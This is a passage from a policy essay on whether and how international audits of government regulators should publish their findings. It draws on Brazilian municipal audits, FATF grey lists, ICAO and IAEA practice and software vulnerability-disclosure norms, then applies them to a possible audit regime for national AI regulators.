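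On average, publishing audits before the election made no significant difference to mayors' chances of re-election, because it hurt corrupt mayors and helped honest ones. Publication reduced the probability of re-election by seven percentage points, or 17%, when the audit found two violations, and by almost fourteen points when it found three. In towns with one local radio station, a report of two violations reduced the probability by eleven points, while a clean report in a town with local radio raised it by seventeen. Voters evidently expected some corruption and reacted when a report showed more or less than they expected.

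This is good evidence that publication can change votes, but replacing a mayor is not the same as correcting a problem. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017) compared municipalities undergoing their first audit with municipalities that had been audited before, since the lottery sometimes picked the same place twice. Auditors found about 8% less corruption in the municipalities with a previous audit. Both groups had faced the same chance of selection, so pre-existing differences are unlikely to explain the result.

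Avis and colleagues then modelled how mayors weigh the gains from corruption against the risk of losing office or facing prosecution. Using this model, they attribute 72% of the fall in corruption to the threat of legal and other non-electoral consequences. A previous audit also made legal action, such as a police operation or a conviction, 20% more likely. Voters therefore seem to have contributed less than police and prosecutors, who received the reports directly and didn't depend on publication.

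Publicity did affect nearby towns. In towns with local media, an additional audit in a neighbouring town reduced corruption by 7.5%, probably because mayors learned that audits were a more serious threat than they had thought. But when Avis and colleagues simulated telling every town about its neighbours' audits, the effect was only modest, because some mayors would learn that audits were rarer than they had feared.

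The prospect of an audit can discourage misconduct even without a change in publication. Avis and colleagues cite an experiment by Zamboni and Litschig, in which the Brazilian government told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them within a year. The announcement raised their audit risk by about 20 percentage points, and the share of procurement cases involving waste or corruption fell by about 20%. If states respond similarly, the IMO may lose some of the benefit of greater disclosure by lengthening its audit cycle from seven years to nine.

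The effects of publication can also wear off. Avis and colleagues, summarising a study by Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe, report that releasing audit reports just before an election in Puerto Rico reduced municipal corruption in the short term, but that the reduction had disappeared by later audits. Mayors in Puerto Rico could anticipate the audits, unlike mayors in Brazil.

The Brazilian results don't apply directly to aviation or shipping. A mayor who takes a bribe knows what to stop doing, and voters know whom to blame. But a minister who underfunds an aviation authority breaks no criminal law, and ICAO has no prosecutors. The nearest equivalent to prosecutors is other governments, which can penalize the state by restricting its airlines. On this reading, the Brazilian evidence supports sending full reports to other governments at least as strongly as it supports publishing them.

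Avis and colleagues separated corruption from mismanagement, such as poor administration without evidence of theft, and found no sign that audits reduced mismanagement. Many of ICAO's findings, including missing training records and too few inspectors, look more like mismanagement than corruption, which is another reason for caution.

### What public lists did to countries weak on money laundering

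The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, assesses countries and publishes lists of those with serious weaknesses. Countries that have promised to fix their problems within an agreed time go on what is commonly called the grey list. Like ICAO, the FATF has no power to fine a government, but banks can respond to its lists by doing less business with the countries on them.

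Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argues that the lists work through market pressure. She finds that listing prompted international banks to move resources away from listed countries and significantly increased the number of states that made terrorist financing a crime. If she is right, release to governments alone would miss an important source of pressure, because private banks need to see the list.

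Other estimates also suggest that listing hurts countries financially. *The Economic Impact of FATF Grey-Listing*, a review by the law firm White & Case, cites an analysis of bank inflows from 2010 to 2015 which found that cross-border liabilities fell by about 16% after listing. Another study in the review found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP when a country was put on the grey list.

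Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, dispute the financial part of this explanation. They say that Morse's result on bank lending depended on data from only ten countries and disappears in the full sample. Banks have reasons to pay little attention to the FATF's lists, because they can buy detailed information about individual clients and consult many other official lists.

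The disagreement is about whether banks punish listed countries, but the lists could influence governments even if banks don't. A finance minister who expects foreign banks to leave may rush a law through parliament before finding out whether they will. Disclosure would then work only as long as ministers believed the threat, which makes the threat a fragile basis for policy.

The effect of a public listing is also hard to isolate, because the FATF doesn't choose countries at random, and a country weak enough to be listed may have been losing investment already. *No Country for Dirty Money?* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025) partly avoids this problem by using the staggered timing of the FATF's evaluations. It finds that stronger rules against money laundering reduced trade between countries by an average of 4% but increased foreign direct investment by 8%. These are effects of the reforms,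 so they don't show whether publishing a list caused the reforms.

Even Morse's main result is about passing laws, which states find easier than implementing them, judging by ICAO's scores. A public list might lead Maravia to give its inspectors the legal power to ground an aircraft, but the inspectors might still not use it.

### Publishing only what remains uncorrected

Publication can also work as a threat that the audited party can avoid by fixing the problem, as it does for accounting firms in the United States. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The Board publishes the part of each inspection report that describes failings in particular audits, without naming the clients. It initially withholds its criticisms of a firm's quality control,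 such as weak training or supervision, and publishes them only if the firm fails to address them to the Board's satisfaction within 12 months of the report.

The Board does carry out its threat to publish, but slowly. In October 2011 it released criticisms of Deloitte, one of the four largest audit firms, from a report it had completed in May 2008. Clients could read about the weaknesses only almost three and a half years after the inspectors had written them up.

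This rule gives the firm a stronger reason to act than immediate publication would. A firm that fixes a confidential criticism avoids the damage of publication, whereas fixing a published one can only limit that damage. States had no such option under the two-year delay that ICAO's members agreed to in 2006, because ICAO was going to publish their results whether or not they improved.

The record under the American rule doesn't prove that firms correct more than they otherwise would, because the rule applies to every firm the Board inspects and there is no similar group under a different rule to compare them with. The Board also judges whether a correction is good enough, and outsiders can't check its judgement because the criticism stays secret if the Board accepts the correction. They can't distinguish a firm that had no weaknesses from one that fixed several just in time.

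ICAO's security audits use a similar arrangement, but the threat is disclosure to other governments. From 2022 to 2024, states dealt with 17 preliminary security concerns before ICAO would have posted them on its secure portal. ICAO confirmed ten other concerns in the same period. If the two counts don't overlap, states avoided posting in nearly two-thirds of cases. Some would surely have acted anyway, since no state wants a serious weakness in its airport security. But the result suggests that a deadline can work without the threat of public embarrassment.

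A 12-month limit would suit some of Maravia's findings better than others. Maravia could hire two inspectors and set up a defect-tracking system within a year, but a new aviation law might need a parliamentary majority that the regulator doesn't control. If every finding had the same deadline, Maravia would have reason to fix the small ones first and leave the law for last. A longer deadline for legislation, with intermediate steps that the auditors could check, would be fairer, though it would leave passengers uninformed for longer.

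Delaying publication is hardest to defend when people are in danger and could protect themselves if they knew. A weakness in training records can wait a year, but if Maravia lets an unsafe airline keep flying, other governments need to know within days. Passengers booked to fly with that airline in the next week would probably want to know as well.

### States that can't pay for the correction

The most serious objection to relying on publicity is that a poor country may already know what is wrong with its aviation authority but lack the money to fix it. Publishing the finding doesn't provide that money, and may scare away airlines and tourists whose spending could have paid for fixing the problem. ICAO's record supports this objection. When about a quarter of states fell behind after the first audits, ICAO mostly blamed a lack of resources and found a lack of political will in very few.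 It gave a similar explanation for the eight states that had not submitted a plan.

Those explanations deserve some scepticism, since a government would rather blame a lack of money than admit indifference. It is also not always clear whether a state is unable or unwilling to correct a deficiency. Maravia's aviation authority can't afford two inspectors because the finance ministry won't pay for them, but the ministry might have found the money by spending less on official cars. Outside pressure could change that decision. If the whole country has only a handful of people qualified to inspect an airliner, however, pressure will not quickly produce more.

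The penalties can also harm airlines and passengers who had nothing to do with the failure. An airline with good maintenance may lose business because its national regulator has a poor score. Blumenkron warns that banning unsafe aircraft from Europe could push older and less well maintained ones onto routes between developing countries, while European airlines take over the banned carriers' routes. European passengers would then be safer, partly because some of the risk had shifted to passengers elsewhere.

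Outside help can make a deficiency easier to correct. ICAO's records show that Djibouti and Swaziland asked for assistance, received it and then underwent new audits. Countries can also share inspectors through a regional body, as several Caribbean and Pacific states do, instead of each trying to employ a full team. Neighbours and donors need to know which skills a state lacks, but the state can tell them without telling the public.

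Publishing an audit could still be useful if it included the response to each deficiency as well as the deficiency itself. Maravia's page might show that the country has too few inspectors, asked in January for two on loan, and had received no offers by September. Readers could then direct some of their criticism at the donors. If the page instead showed that Maravia had turned down two free inspectors, its government would find it much harder to blame a lack of money.

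## How security-relevant findings are handled

ICAO publishes safety audit results but not security audit results, on the grounds that details of security gaps could help "bad actors" plan attacks. Publishing a finding about a worn aircraft part can't make the part more likely to fail, but an attacker may read a security audit before choosing where to strike.

A security-relevant finding is one whose details could help someone cause harm before the state fixes the weakness. Governments may also want to keep findings private for other reasons. The design of a baggage scanner may be its manufacturer's trade secret, a neighbour's refusal to share passenger lists may be diplomatically awkward, and a minister who cancelled an airport's fine would be embarrassed if people found out. Some of this information may deserve protection, but it wouldn't help anyone attack an aircraft, so a government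 that wants to withhold it should have to give the real reason.

### A test for withholding details

An audit body could apply the same test to each detail. It would withhold the detail until a stated date if the detail could help someone cause harm, the people who might misuse it don't already know it, and the state can fix the weakness by that date. If the detail wouldn't help anyone cause harm, or those people already know it, there is no security reason to withhold it.

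The test works better on details than on whole findings. Suppose Maravia's second airport, Lowen, should have five security inspectors but has only two. Inspectors check the work of the guards and screeners, so the shortage alone doesn't show anyone how to get past security. But if the finding adds that nobody has inspected the cargo gate in the evenings since March, a smuggler who reads it learns where and when to go.

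The guards at the gate already know this, and a patient observer could work it out, but a published report would also tell people who have never been to Lowen. They could trust it because auditors had checked it. By contrast, readers would learn little from hearing that Maravia has a national shortage of qualified security inspectors with enough legal authority, because ICAO already tells the public that this is a significant obstacle in 39% of audited states.

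Hiring three inspectors might take Maravia a year, but moving one of the existing two to the evening shift might take a week. The audit body could therefore publish the national shortage immediately, and name the gate and hours affected once it has checked that someone covers the evenings. The case for withholding the number of inspectors at Lowen is less clear. Withholding it would be reasonable until the new shift starts, but not until Maravia has filled every post.

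Other invented details from Maravia's audit give different answers:

| Detail | Answers to the test | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The scanners at Lowen miss small amounts of explosive | Harmful, not known, and fixable within days | Withhold until auditors have checked the new settings |
| Maravia has no national rule on scanner settings | Of little use to an attacker without knowing the settings at a particular airport | Publish |
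| Part of the perimeter fence has fallen down beside a public road | Harmful, but visible to anyone who drives past | Publish, although Maravia should mend the fence first |
| The layout of the old terminal lets arriving passengers avoid a checkpoint | Harmful, not widely known, and not fixable until Maravia rebuilds the terminal in eight years | Withhold the layout, require extra guards, and review the decision every year |
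| The minister cancelled a fine for poor screening | Embarrassing | Publish |

The terminal is the hardest case. If the third question were a strict condition, the audit body would have to publish the weakness because Maravia couldn't fix it soon, which would be reckless. But if the audit body dropped the question, Maravia could keep any expensive problem secret for as long as it refused to pay for a fix. Adding guards as a temporary measure solves part of this problem. They can protect the checkpoint within a month, even if the layout stays the same, and after that the details are much less useful to an attacker.

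ICAO's security auditors already grade findings by priority, which could help with the first question. ICAO's *USAP-CMA Activity Process Reporting* (2024), a training presentation for governments, describes four levels. "Very high" covers serious deficiencies in critical security controls, while "low" covers deficiencies in policies, programmes and regulations. Its sample finding, graded medium, is that an invented country called Usapia has no method of using risk to decide how often to inspect. A reader would learn that Usapia plans its inspections badly, but not which airports it neglects. ICAO could probably publish this finding under the test, but its actual rules make it confidential.

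### ICAO's safety and security audits

ICAO decides what to release mainly by the type of audit. It is fairly open with safety results, but it treats everything from the Universal Security Audit Programme (USAP) as sensitive. ICAO launched the programme in 2002 and had audited 188 states under it by the end of 2024.

ICAO's security audit reports are confidential even from other governments. ICAO keeps the reports and all related documents under physical controls and releases them only to the audited state. Under the agreement a state signs before its audit, only officials of that state and ICAO staff who need to know may read the report.

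In 2007 the ICAO Assembly asked the Council to consider a limited exception to confidentiality, because governments needed to know about unresolved security problems abroad. Under the present rules, governments receive two charts for each audited state. One shows how well the state has implemented the eight critical elements of security oversight, and the other shows how far it complies with Annex 17, which contains ICAO's security standards.

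| Information from a security audit | Other governments | The public |
|---|---|---|
| Full report, with findings and recommendations | Nothing | Nothing |
| Scores for the state | Two charts on a secure website | Nothing |
| Unresolved urgent concern | The state's name, and later the general area of the problem | Worldwide totals |
| Common weaknesses | An annual analysis of results | Percentages of states, without names |

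Even the charts could give an attacker some help. The compliance chart in ICAO's training presentation has a bar for each of 19 topics, including access control, cabin baggage and cargo. A very low bar for cargo might suggest which country to target first, though it wouldn't show which warehouse to enter. An overall score is much less useful to an attacker because it combines results for cargo with those for training records and aviation law.

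ICAO has a faster procedure for significant security concerns. It defines these as cases where a state creates an immediate risk by letting aviation activities continue without effective minimum security, for example in screening passengers or guarding aircraft. Suppose the auditors see guards at Lowen loading unscreened cargo onto passenger flights. They tell Maravia about a preliminary concern before they leave. An ICAO committee then has 15 days to confirm it. If it does, Maravia receives a letter with the detailed finding and has up to 15 more days to act.

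If Maravia acts in time and tells ICAO, ICAO holds back the notice to other governments and sends a team to check. If Maravia doesn't act, ICAO tells all member states about a month after the audit that Maravia has an unresolved concern, but not what it is. If the problem still exists after three months, ICAO also tells them the audit area, which here would be cargo.

This protects the details well but leaves other governments with little to act on. A country that receives four flights a day from Maravia can ask what is wrong and rescreen arriving cargo and passengers. But until it knows that the problem is cargo, it may waste money searching passengers, or do nothing because it can't justify the delays. When there is an urgent safety concern, by contrast, governments get the full technical details, so they can respond to the actual problem.

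The difference exists because a secure website for 193 governments has many readers, and a government may distrust some of them or doubt that they can keep a secret. ICAO could reduce this risk by telling only the countries that receive flights from Lowen. The audited state could also share the details itself. According to a European paper in *Notas de estudio y/o informativas que presentará la CEAC* (2013), a collection circulated by the Latin American Civil Aviation Commission (CLAC), ICAO's 2012 security conference encouraged states to share their audit results securely so that donors could direct help to where it was needed.

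The public learns even less about urgent security concerns. At the end of 2024, ICAO named the six states with unresolved safety concerns, including Bhutan, which had a serious problem with safety oversight. For security, it reported only a total of 24 concerns in 11 states, so travellers could not find out which countries had let flights continue without effective minimum security.

ICAO's members still support this arrangement. In 2025 the Assembly's Executive Committee sent the full Assembly a text that endorsed "a limited level of disclosure" for security audits. ICAO says the aim is to tell governments about unresolved concerns while keeping sensitive information from the public. According to ICAO's *Rapport du Comité exécutif sur le point 14 de l’ordre du jour* (2025), a task force is also reviewing the whole security audit programme. Its stated aims are to make the programme more effective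 and more responsive to risk, and do not include making it more open.

### Reviews of nuclear regulators and of nuclear security

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also reviews safety and security separately. Its Integrated Regulatory Review Service examines how a country regulates nuclear and radiation safety, while its International Physical Protection Advisory Service examines how it protects nuclear material and facilities against theft and sabotage.

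Governments often publish the safety reviews. The IAEA reviewed Japan's regulator from 26 January to 6 February 2026 and sent its report on 6 May. The regulator's web page with the report, *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA* (Nuclear Regulation Authority, 2026), is dated 13 May. A Latvian government website carries the IAEA's *Report of the Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Mission*, which covers a visit in October 2024. The host government seems to decide whether to publish. When the IAEA finished a review of 15 British regulatory bodies in 2019, the United Kingdom planned to publish the report if ministers agreed, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA completes first full-scope IRRS mission to the UK* (2019).

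Reports from physical protection missions stay secret, and the IAEA describes each as a "Final Strictly Confidential Report". Other countries can still learn from them through the IAEA booklet *International Physical Protection Advisory Service*, which presents 100 good practices collected from 100 missions. Good practices are easier to publish than weaknesses because they show how to protect a reactor without identifying one that lacks protection.

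The IAEA also reduces the need for redaction by keeping safety and security apart from the start. According to the IAEA, a full safety review has ten core modules, plus an optional one on the interface with nuclear security. A government that leaves out the optional module should have fewer sensitive passages to remove before publication.

Safety and security findings can't be separated completely, because knowing about some safety problems would help a saboteur. Latvia's review covered the transport of radioactive material. Publishing a finding that drivers lack training would be fairly harmless, but publishing their usual route and stopping place could help a saboteur. In aviation, a safety auditor might report that a control tower has no backup power. ICAO shares safety findings with all governments, so a rule based only on the type of audit could release that detail too widely. The same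 rule could keep Usapia's harmless planning problem secret.

The nuclear reviews are weaker evidence about disclosure than ICAO's audits. Governments request the nuclear reviews, and can choose which modules a physical protection mission will cover. The Stanley Center (2019) quotes IAEA guidelines that describe such a mission as "not a regulatory inspection or an audit against set codes and standards". A government that invites advisers has less reason to hide problems from them than one that must accept auditors. Japan's quick publication therefore doesn't show that a country would be equally open about a compulsory, scored audit.

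### Ways to limit who sees the details

Redaction means removing the dangerous details from a finding and publishing the rest. The original finding about Lowen might read: "No inspector has checked the cargo gate at Lowen after 18:00 since March, because three of the five inspector posts are vacant." The public version could read: "The authority does not inspect all access points often enough, because it has too few inspectors." This wording is better than black bars over the name and the time, which would draw attention to what is missing. Even "at one airport" would be too specific if Maravia had only two.

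Security-relevant findings are easier to handle if auditors write them in two parts from the start, with the general failure in the main report and its location in a confidential annex. Otherwise, somebody has to edit a finished report under pressure from the government criticised in it. The IMO's new exception for "sensitive" material is so broad that a government could easily apply it to embarrassing material.

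A state can also let auditors read a document without giving them a copy. IMO's *Member State Manual to Assist in the Preparation for the Audit* suggests this for confidential papers, because auditors should in principle have access to everything relevant but a state may restrict access in certain cases. Maravia could show the auditors its port security plan in a locked room and then return it to the safe, so that nobody could leak it from the auditors' laptops.

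The drawback is that the evidence stays with Maravia, the party being audited. If Maravia later disputes the finding, the auditors have only their notes, and Maravia may have changed the plan. The auditors could protect themselves by recording a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code computed from its contents that almost certainly changes if anyone edits even one word. The code reveals nothing useful about the plan, but it lets the auditors check later whether Maravia is showing them the same version.

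Audit bodies also restrict what their own people can do with information. IMO auditors must sign a statement of confidentiality before they can open a state's audit file. The statement covers everything they learn, in any form, and trainee auditors who join as observers must sign it too. For its security audits, ICAO has adopted an encrypted filing system and a secure way to send and receive sensitive material. These measures reduce careless leaks, but a signed statement offers less protection when an auditor's own government wants the information.

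The IMO's first-round limit of one authorised reader per government also makes it possible to trace who opened a report, because the accounts are named. With 176 member states, it could still mean 176 readers. That may be acceptable for a finding that port inspectors abroad need to act on, provided that the authorised reader tells them, but it is too many for a finding that gives the hours when a gate is unguarded.

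### Releasing the details after repair

Software researchers have long dealt with the same problem. Someone who finds a flaw in a program can report it privately to the program's maker and set a deadline for a fix before publishing the details. The deadline matters because companies used to leave some reported flaws unfixed for months or years, and attackers could discover them independently in the meantime.

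Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in software from many companies, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. If the company releases a fix within that time, the team waits another 30 days so that users can install it. It allows only seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University generally allows 45 days.

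In July 2025 Project Zero also began a trial in which it announces the company, the product and the deadline's expiry date within about a week of reporting a flaw, but leaves out the technical details. ICAO's notices about security concerns are similar, except that only governments can read them and ICAO does not publish the details when a deadline passes.

An audit body could copy much of this. It could give Maravia 30 days to put an inspector on the evening shift at Lowen, in line with ICAO's advice that states should ideally deal with very high priority findings within 30 days. The auditors would verify the change, then publish what had been wrong a month later. Readers would learn about the failure and its remedy, and an inspector would already be at the gate if an attacker tried to use the information.

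The audit body should not copy the software practice of automatically releasing details about an unfixed weakness. When researchers publish an unfixed software flaw, users can often turn off the program or change a setting. Passengers can't all avoid Lowen by the next morning, and people who live next to the airport can do little to protect themselves. An airport also needs longer to fix a weakness, because it has to hire guards and pour concrete, whereas a software company can send a repair to millions of computers in a day. If Maravia misses its deadline, the audit body should therefore widen disclosure in steps. It could first give the details to governments whose citizens are at risk, then tell the public that Maravia has an overdue security problem, without identifying the gate.

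Describing a weakness may be dangerous even after it is repaired, because other airports may have the same one. Software has this problem too, since many users install fixes late. Before publishing, the audit body could send other regulators a description that doesn't name Lowen and give them time to check their own gates. ICAO's members already accept this principle for computer security. Resolution A42-19, in ICAO's *Resolutions Adopted by the Assembly* (2025), calls on governments and industry to systematically share information on vulnerabilities and ways to reduce the risk.

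Researchers such as Project Zero can publish a flaw without the company's permission, but an audit body such as ICAO depends on an agreement with each state. It would have to put the release date in that agreement before the audit.

### When states call embarrassment security

The main objection to any security exception is that governments will abuse it. An official who wants to hide a bad result can claim that publication would help terrorists, and outsiders can't check the claim without seeing the result.

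In 1948 a US Air Force B-29 crashed in Georgia while testing secret electronic equipment. The widows of three civilians who died sued the government and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, saying that releasing it would endanger national security, and in 1953 the Supreme Court accepted this without reading the report. When the report became public decades later, it described maintenance failures but gave no details of how the secret equipment worked. The families went back to court but lost in 2005, when an appeals court held that the government's original claim could also have referred to information about the aircraft itself. People who had read the report could therefore still disagree about whether the Air Force had withheld it to protect a secret or to protect its reputation.

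Governments have publicised summaries of their own security audits, which suggests that such summaries are not always dangerous. *Oman Records Strong Performance in Aviation Security Compliance* (2025), from Oman's Civil Aviation Authority, announced a good result from an audit that February. *ICAO audit shows strong improvement in Thailand's aviation security standards* (2025), in The Nation (Thailand), appeared one day after the auditors finished their visit. ICAO allows itself 60 days to write its report, so the news must have come from the preliminary results.

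In March 2024, Nigeria's airport authority said that the leader of ICAO's team had announced a strong performance. Nigerian NewsDirect's *Nigeria’s performance in latest ICAO USAP-CMA audit declines to 71.04%* later reported a much less flattering result. The 71.04% score is close to the world averages for security oversight and for compliance with the security standards, the latter of which was 70.65% at the end of 2024. The score could hardly have helped an attacker plan anything, but Nigerians could compare it with the airport authority's account.

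A low score might be more useful to an attacker than a high one, so Oman's announcement of a high score doesn't prove that every country could safely publish. But if states may release good scores and keep bad ones secret, readers will guess which countries have bad ones anyway. A rule that treated all overall scores the same way would be fairer.

Audit bodies can also withhold embarrassing information. ICAO's activity plan for safety audits lists postponed and cancelled audits with the reasons, but only member states can read it. Knowing that a government had asked for a later date seems unlikely to help an attacker.

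An independent reviewer could check whether a state's security claims are genuine. The reviewer would read the full finding, apply the test to each passage the state wanted to withhold, and allow only the narrowest redaction that removed the danger. If Maravia asked to withhold everything about Lowen, for example, the reviewer might let it remove the gate and the hours but not the cancelled fine. The reviewer shouldn't work for the audited state or be an auditor who hopes to be invited to the next audit.

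The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel does something similar for classified documents in the United States. Its members, officials from several agencies, hear appeals from people whose requests for declassification have failed. In its first two decades, the panel released most of the documents it ruled on, in whole or in part. So a second group of officials, with full access to the documents, often disagreed with the first. This doesn't show that most classified documents are harmless, because people probably appeal when they suspect that secrecy is unjustified.

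Reviewers have their own reason to be cautious about releasing details, because everyone will blame them if an attack follows, but hardly anyone will notice if they keep a harmless finding secret. States may also question their neutrality. In 2025 Russia, one of the six states with a published safety concern, asked ICAO to consider a politically neutral procedure for applying and keeping that label. A reviewer would face similar complaints, so it would help to have several reviewers from different regions and to publish the reasons for each decision in general terms.

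Expiry dates make it harder for passages to stay secret through inertia. Each withheld passage would become public on a set date unless the state persuaded the reviewer that the danger remained. President Obama's 2009 executive order on classified information required officials to set a date or event for declassification and forbade them to classify information to "prevent embarrassment to a person, organization, or agency".

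The audit body should end a finding's secrecy on the date the auditors expect the danger to be under control, which for the cargo gate is when the evening shift starts. It shouldn't simply copy the date from the state's corrective action plan. In a training presentation, ICAO tells states to enter 31 December 2099 as the completion date for actions that continue indefinitely, such as regular inspections. Using that date would let Maravia keep a finding confidential for more than 70 years.

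Publishing the number of withheld findings would let outsiders look for misuse of secrecy without learning the details. If Maravia withholds 6 of 210 findings and its neighbour withholds 90 of 180, the neighbour may have more serious security problems, but it should have to explain why half of its findings are too dangerous to publish. Publishing the ages of the withheld findings would also help, because a state that always misses its repair dates may be using secrecy to avoid the work.

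Simple totals can already reveal a lot. ICAO identified ten security concerns between 2022 and 2024, and 24 were unresolved at the end of that period. At most ten of the 24 could therefore have been new:

24 − 10 = 14

Some security concerns stayed open long after states had missed ICAO's deadline for telling other governments. At least 14 had been open for more than three years, compared with only one of the nine unresolved safety concerns.

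Secrecy may have contributed, since the public couldn't press these governments to act. But some of them may be at war or unable to pay for better security, and ICAO carried out only seven missions in those three years to check whether problems had been fixed. Although the totals can't show which explanation is right, they show that some dangers have lasted for years, so journalists and legislators can ask their own government whether it is one of the 11.

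The number of withheld findings can mislead if a state combines ten weaknesses into one finding, so the audit body should count the findings itself, using the same rules for every state. Even the number may reveal too much about a very small country. If the country had one airport and one withheld finding, labelled "cargo", an attacker would have a good idea where to look. The audit body could instead publish only the total for a group of countries until that country had fixed the problem.

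## What an audit regime for national AI regulators should disclose

As of December 2026, no international body appears to audit national AI regulators the way ICAO audits aviation authorities. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) website that carries *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* also has an index of countries' progress in implementing the OECD's recommendation on AI, but the index reviews national policy rather than the work of a particular regulator. According to Mills (2026), in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*, the United Nations has a scientific panel of 40 experts, whose three-year term began in February 2026. The panel assesses the effects of AI rather than the governments that regulate it.

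The European Union comes closest to having a regular check on national AI regulators. Article 70 of its AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires member states to report every two years on the money and staff of their AI authorities and to assess whether these are adequate. The European Commission passes the reports to a board of national representatives, which can make recommendations. But each government assesses its own authorities, and the article doesn't require anyone to publish the results.

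### Proposals for an international audit

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes a plan similar to aviation's, with features borrowed from ICAO, the IMO and the FATF. An International AI Organization would certify jurisdictions, not companies or individual AI projects, by judging whether a government's oversight met international standards. Other states would enforce certification by banning imports of goods whose supply chains embody AI from an uncertified state. They could also refuse to sell that state specialised AI hardware.

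A certificate like this can't be secret. If Maravia lost it, customs officers and chip suppliers in many countries would have to know that, though not why, and in practice the loss would become public. A certification scheme must therefore publish at least a name, a yes or no, and a date. This reveals less than ICAO's percentages, but much more depends on it, so the auditors could come under the kind of pressure that led World Bank staff to alter China's data in *Doing Business*.

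Proposals from 2025 draw more on nuclear inspection. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) starts from the risk that governments with lax rules will undercut those with strict ones. It proposes an international agency that would help harmonise national regimes and audit compliance with its standards. Countries might eventually let the agency's auditors run tests in their data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out a sequence in which a state declares its activities, a verifier checks the declaration, and enforcement follows. The IAEA works this way, checking compliance itself but referring apparent breaches to states, mainly through the UN Security Council.

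*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes checking states' compliance partly through mechanisms built into AI chips. The chips would produce compliance logs automatically, the international body would conduct scheduled reviews, and auditors would examine disputed cases. A first breach would lead to compulsory repairs and closer monitoring, and a lasting one to suspension of certification. Much of the checking would happen locally, so a state could prove its compliance without handing over sensitive data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a less formal proposal by Heim and colleagues to copy the FATF's common standards and peer review without a treaty.

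Most of the newer plans focus on computers and companies. An inspection of a data centre could show that a Maravian company had broken a rule, but not whether Maravia's regulator would have noticed. Trager and colleagues' certificate and the FATF's peer reviews come closer to an oversight audit, because they cover what the government does.

Governments have so far agreed only to consider the idea. In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called on UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI passed agreed thresholds. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). An audit scheme without the United States and China would leave out the governments responsible for most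 of the leading developers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has promised to keep seeking an agreement despite American resistance.

### What the auditors would check

An AI audit could borrow ICAO's method of standard questions. The table gives one question for each of six areas.

| Area | A question the auditors might ask | Evidence they could request |
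|---|---|---|
| Legal powers | Can the regulator enter a company's premises, demand records and stop the use of a model? | The law, and any orders the regulator has issued |
| Staff | Does it employ enough people who can test a model, or judge a company's own tests? | Filled posts, qualifications and completed tests |
| Access to models | Can its staff test a model before release, and test versions that a company uses only internally? | Access agreements and test records |
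| Incident reporting | Does it check companies' reports against their logs? | Incident files, with dates |
| Independence | Can a minister who wants investment overrule a safety decision? | Rules on appointments and money, and past decisions |
| Security | Does it check how companies protect their models, and protect its own files? | Inspection notes and lists of who has access |

California would have trouble with the first question. Its frontier AI law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), tells the state's Office of Emergency Services to collect and review incident reports. The law itself gives the office no power to enter a company or test a model. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. The attorney general may be able to investigate under other laws, so an auditor would have to look at the whole legal system rather than this law alone.

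According to Uuk, the European Commission already faces criticism over the pace and resourcing of its AI Act enforcement. Raw staff headcounts could mislead because they don't distinguish lawyers from people who can test whether a model will help someone attack a power grid, and a regulator needs more than one good tester to supervise five companies.

A regulator's access to models may be the hardest area to judge from paperwork. It might have a legal right to test every model but have used that right only once, on an old version, with a company engineer choosing the questions. The auditors would need to see what the regulator's staff had tried.

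### Where aviation's pattern fails

ICAO's safety programme and the IMO's new rules both give other governments more audit information than they give the public. This makes sense when a government needs the details to decide whether to admit a foreign aircraft or ship. It may be the wrong approach for AI, because the governments with the most use for the details may also be the most likely to misuse them.

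The clearest example concerns a model's weights, the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. A thief with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Suppose Maravia now has one of the world's leading AI developers, an invented company called Ostrel, and auditors learn that contractors can copy Ostrel's weights from home. If the audit body posted that finding on a secure website for all governments, several intelligence services would learn where to start if they wanted to steal the weights. They would learn almost nothing from a public statement that Maravia scored 54%. Publishing only the result can therefore be safer than sharing the full report with member states.

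This secrecy harms importing countries. Most countries host no leading developer, and their people use models that another government supervises, much as passengers depend on a foreign airline's regulator. The audit body would do better to give all members the same limited information, and leave Maravia free to tell its allies more, than to send details only to the governments that need them. If it briefed Maravia's allies and refused Maravia's rivals, the rivals would have little reason to let its auditors in.

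Anonymous digests wouldn't help much either. The IMO can hide a weak maritime office among 165 audited states, but only a few states host leading AI developers. Suppose there are three, and a digest reports that two of their regulators never checked how companies protect their model weights. The government of the third state knows that its own regulator passed, so it can identify the other two. Anyone else who guesses that a particular regulator failed has a two-in-three chance of being right. To keep the states anonymous, the digest would have to leave out how many regulators failed, or wait until those regulators had started making the checks.

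Timing is another difference. Under ICAO's 2006 timetable, about nine months passed between the visit and the published report. A thief who hears about an unguarded account may need only days to use it, and nobody can recall stolen weights. Access can also leak through companies the regulator never thought to inspect. In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, was investigating a report of unauthorised access to Mythos, a model it had given to only a few companies. According to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, the suspected route was an outside vendor's systems, and Anthropic had found no breach of its own systems.

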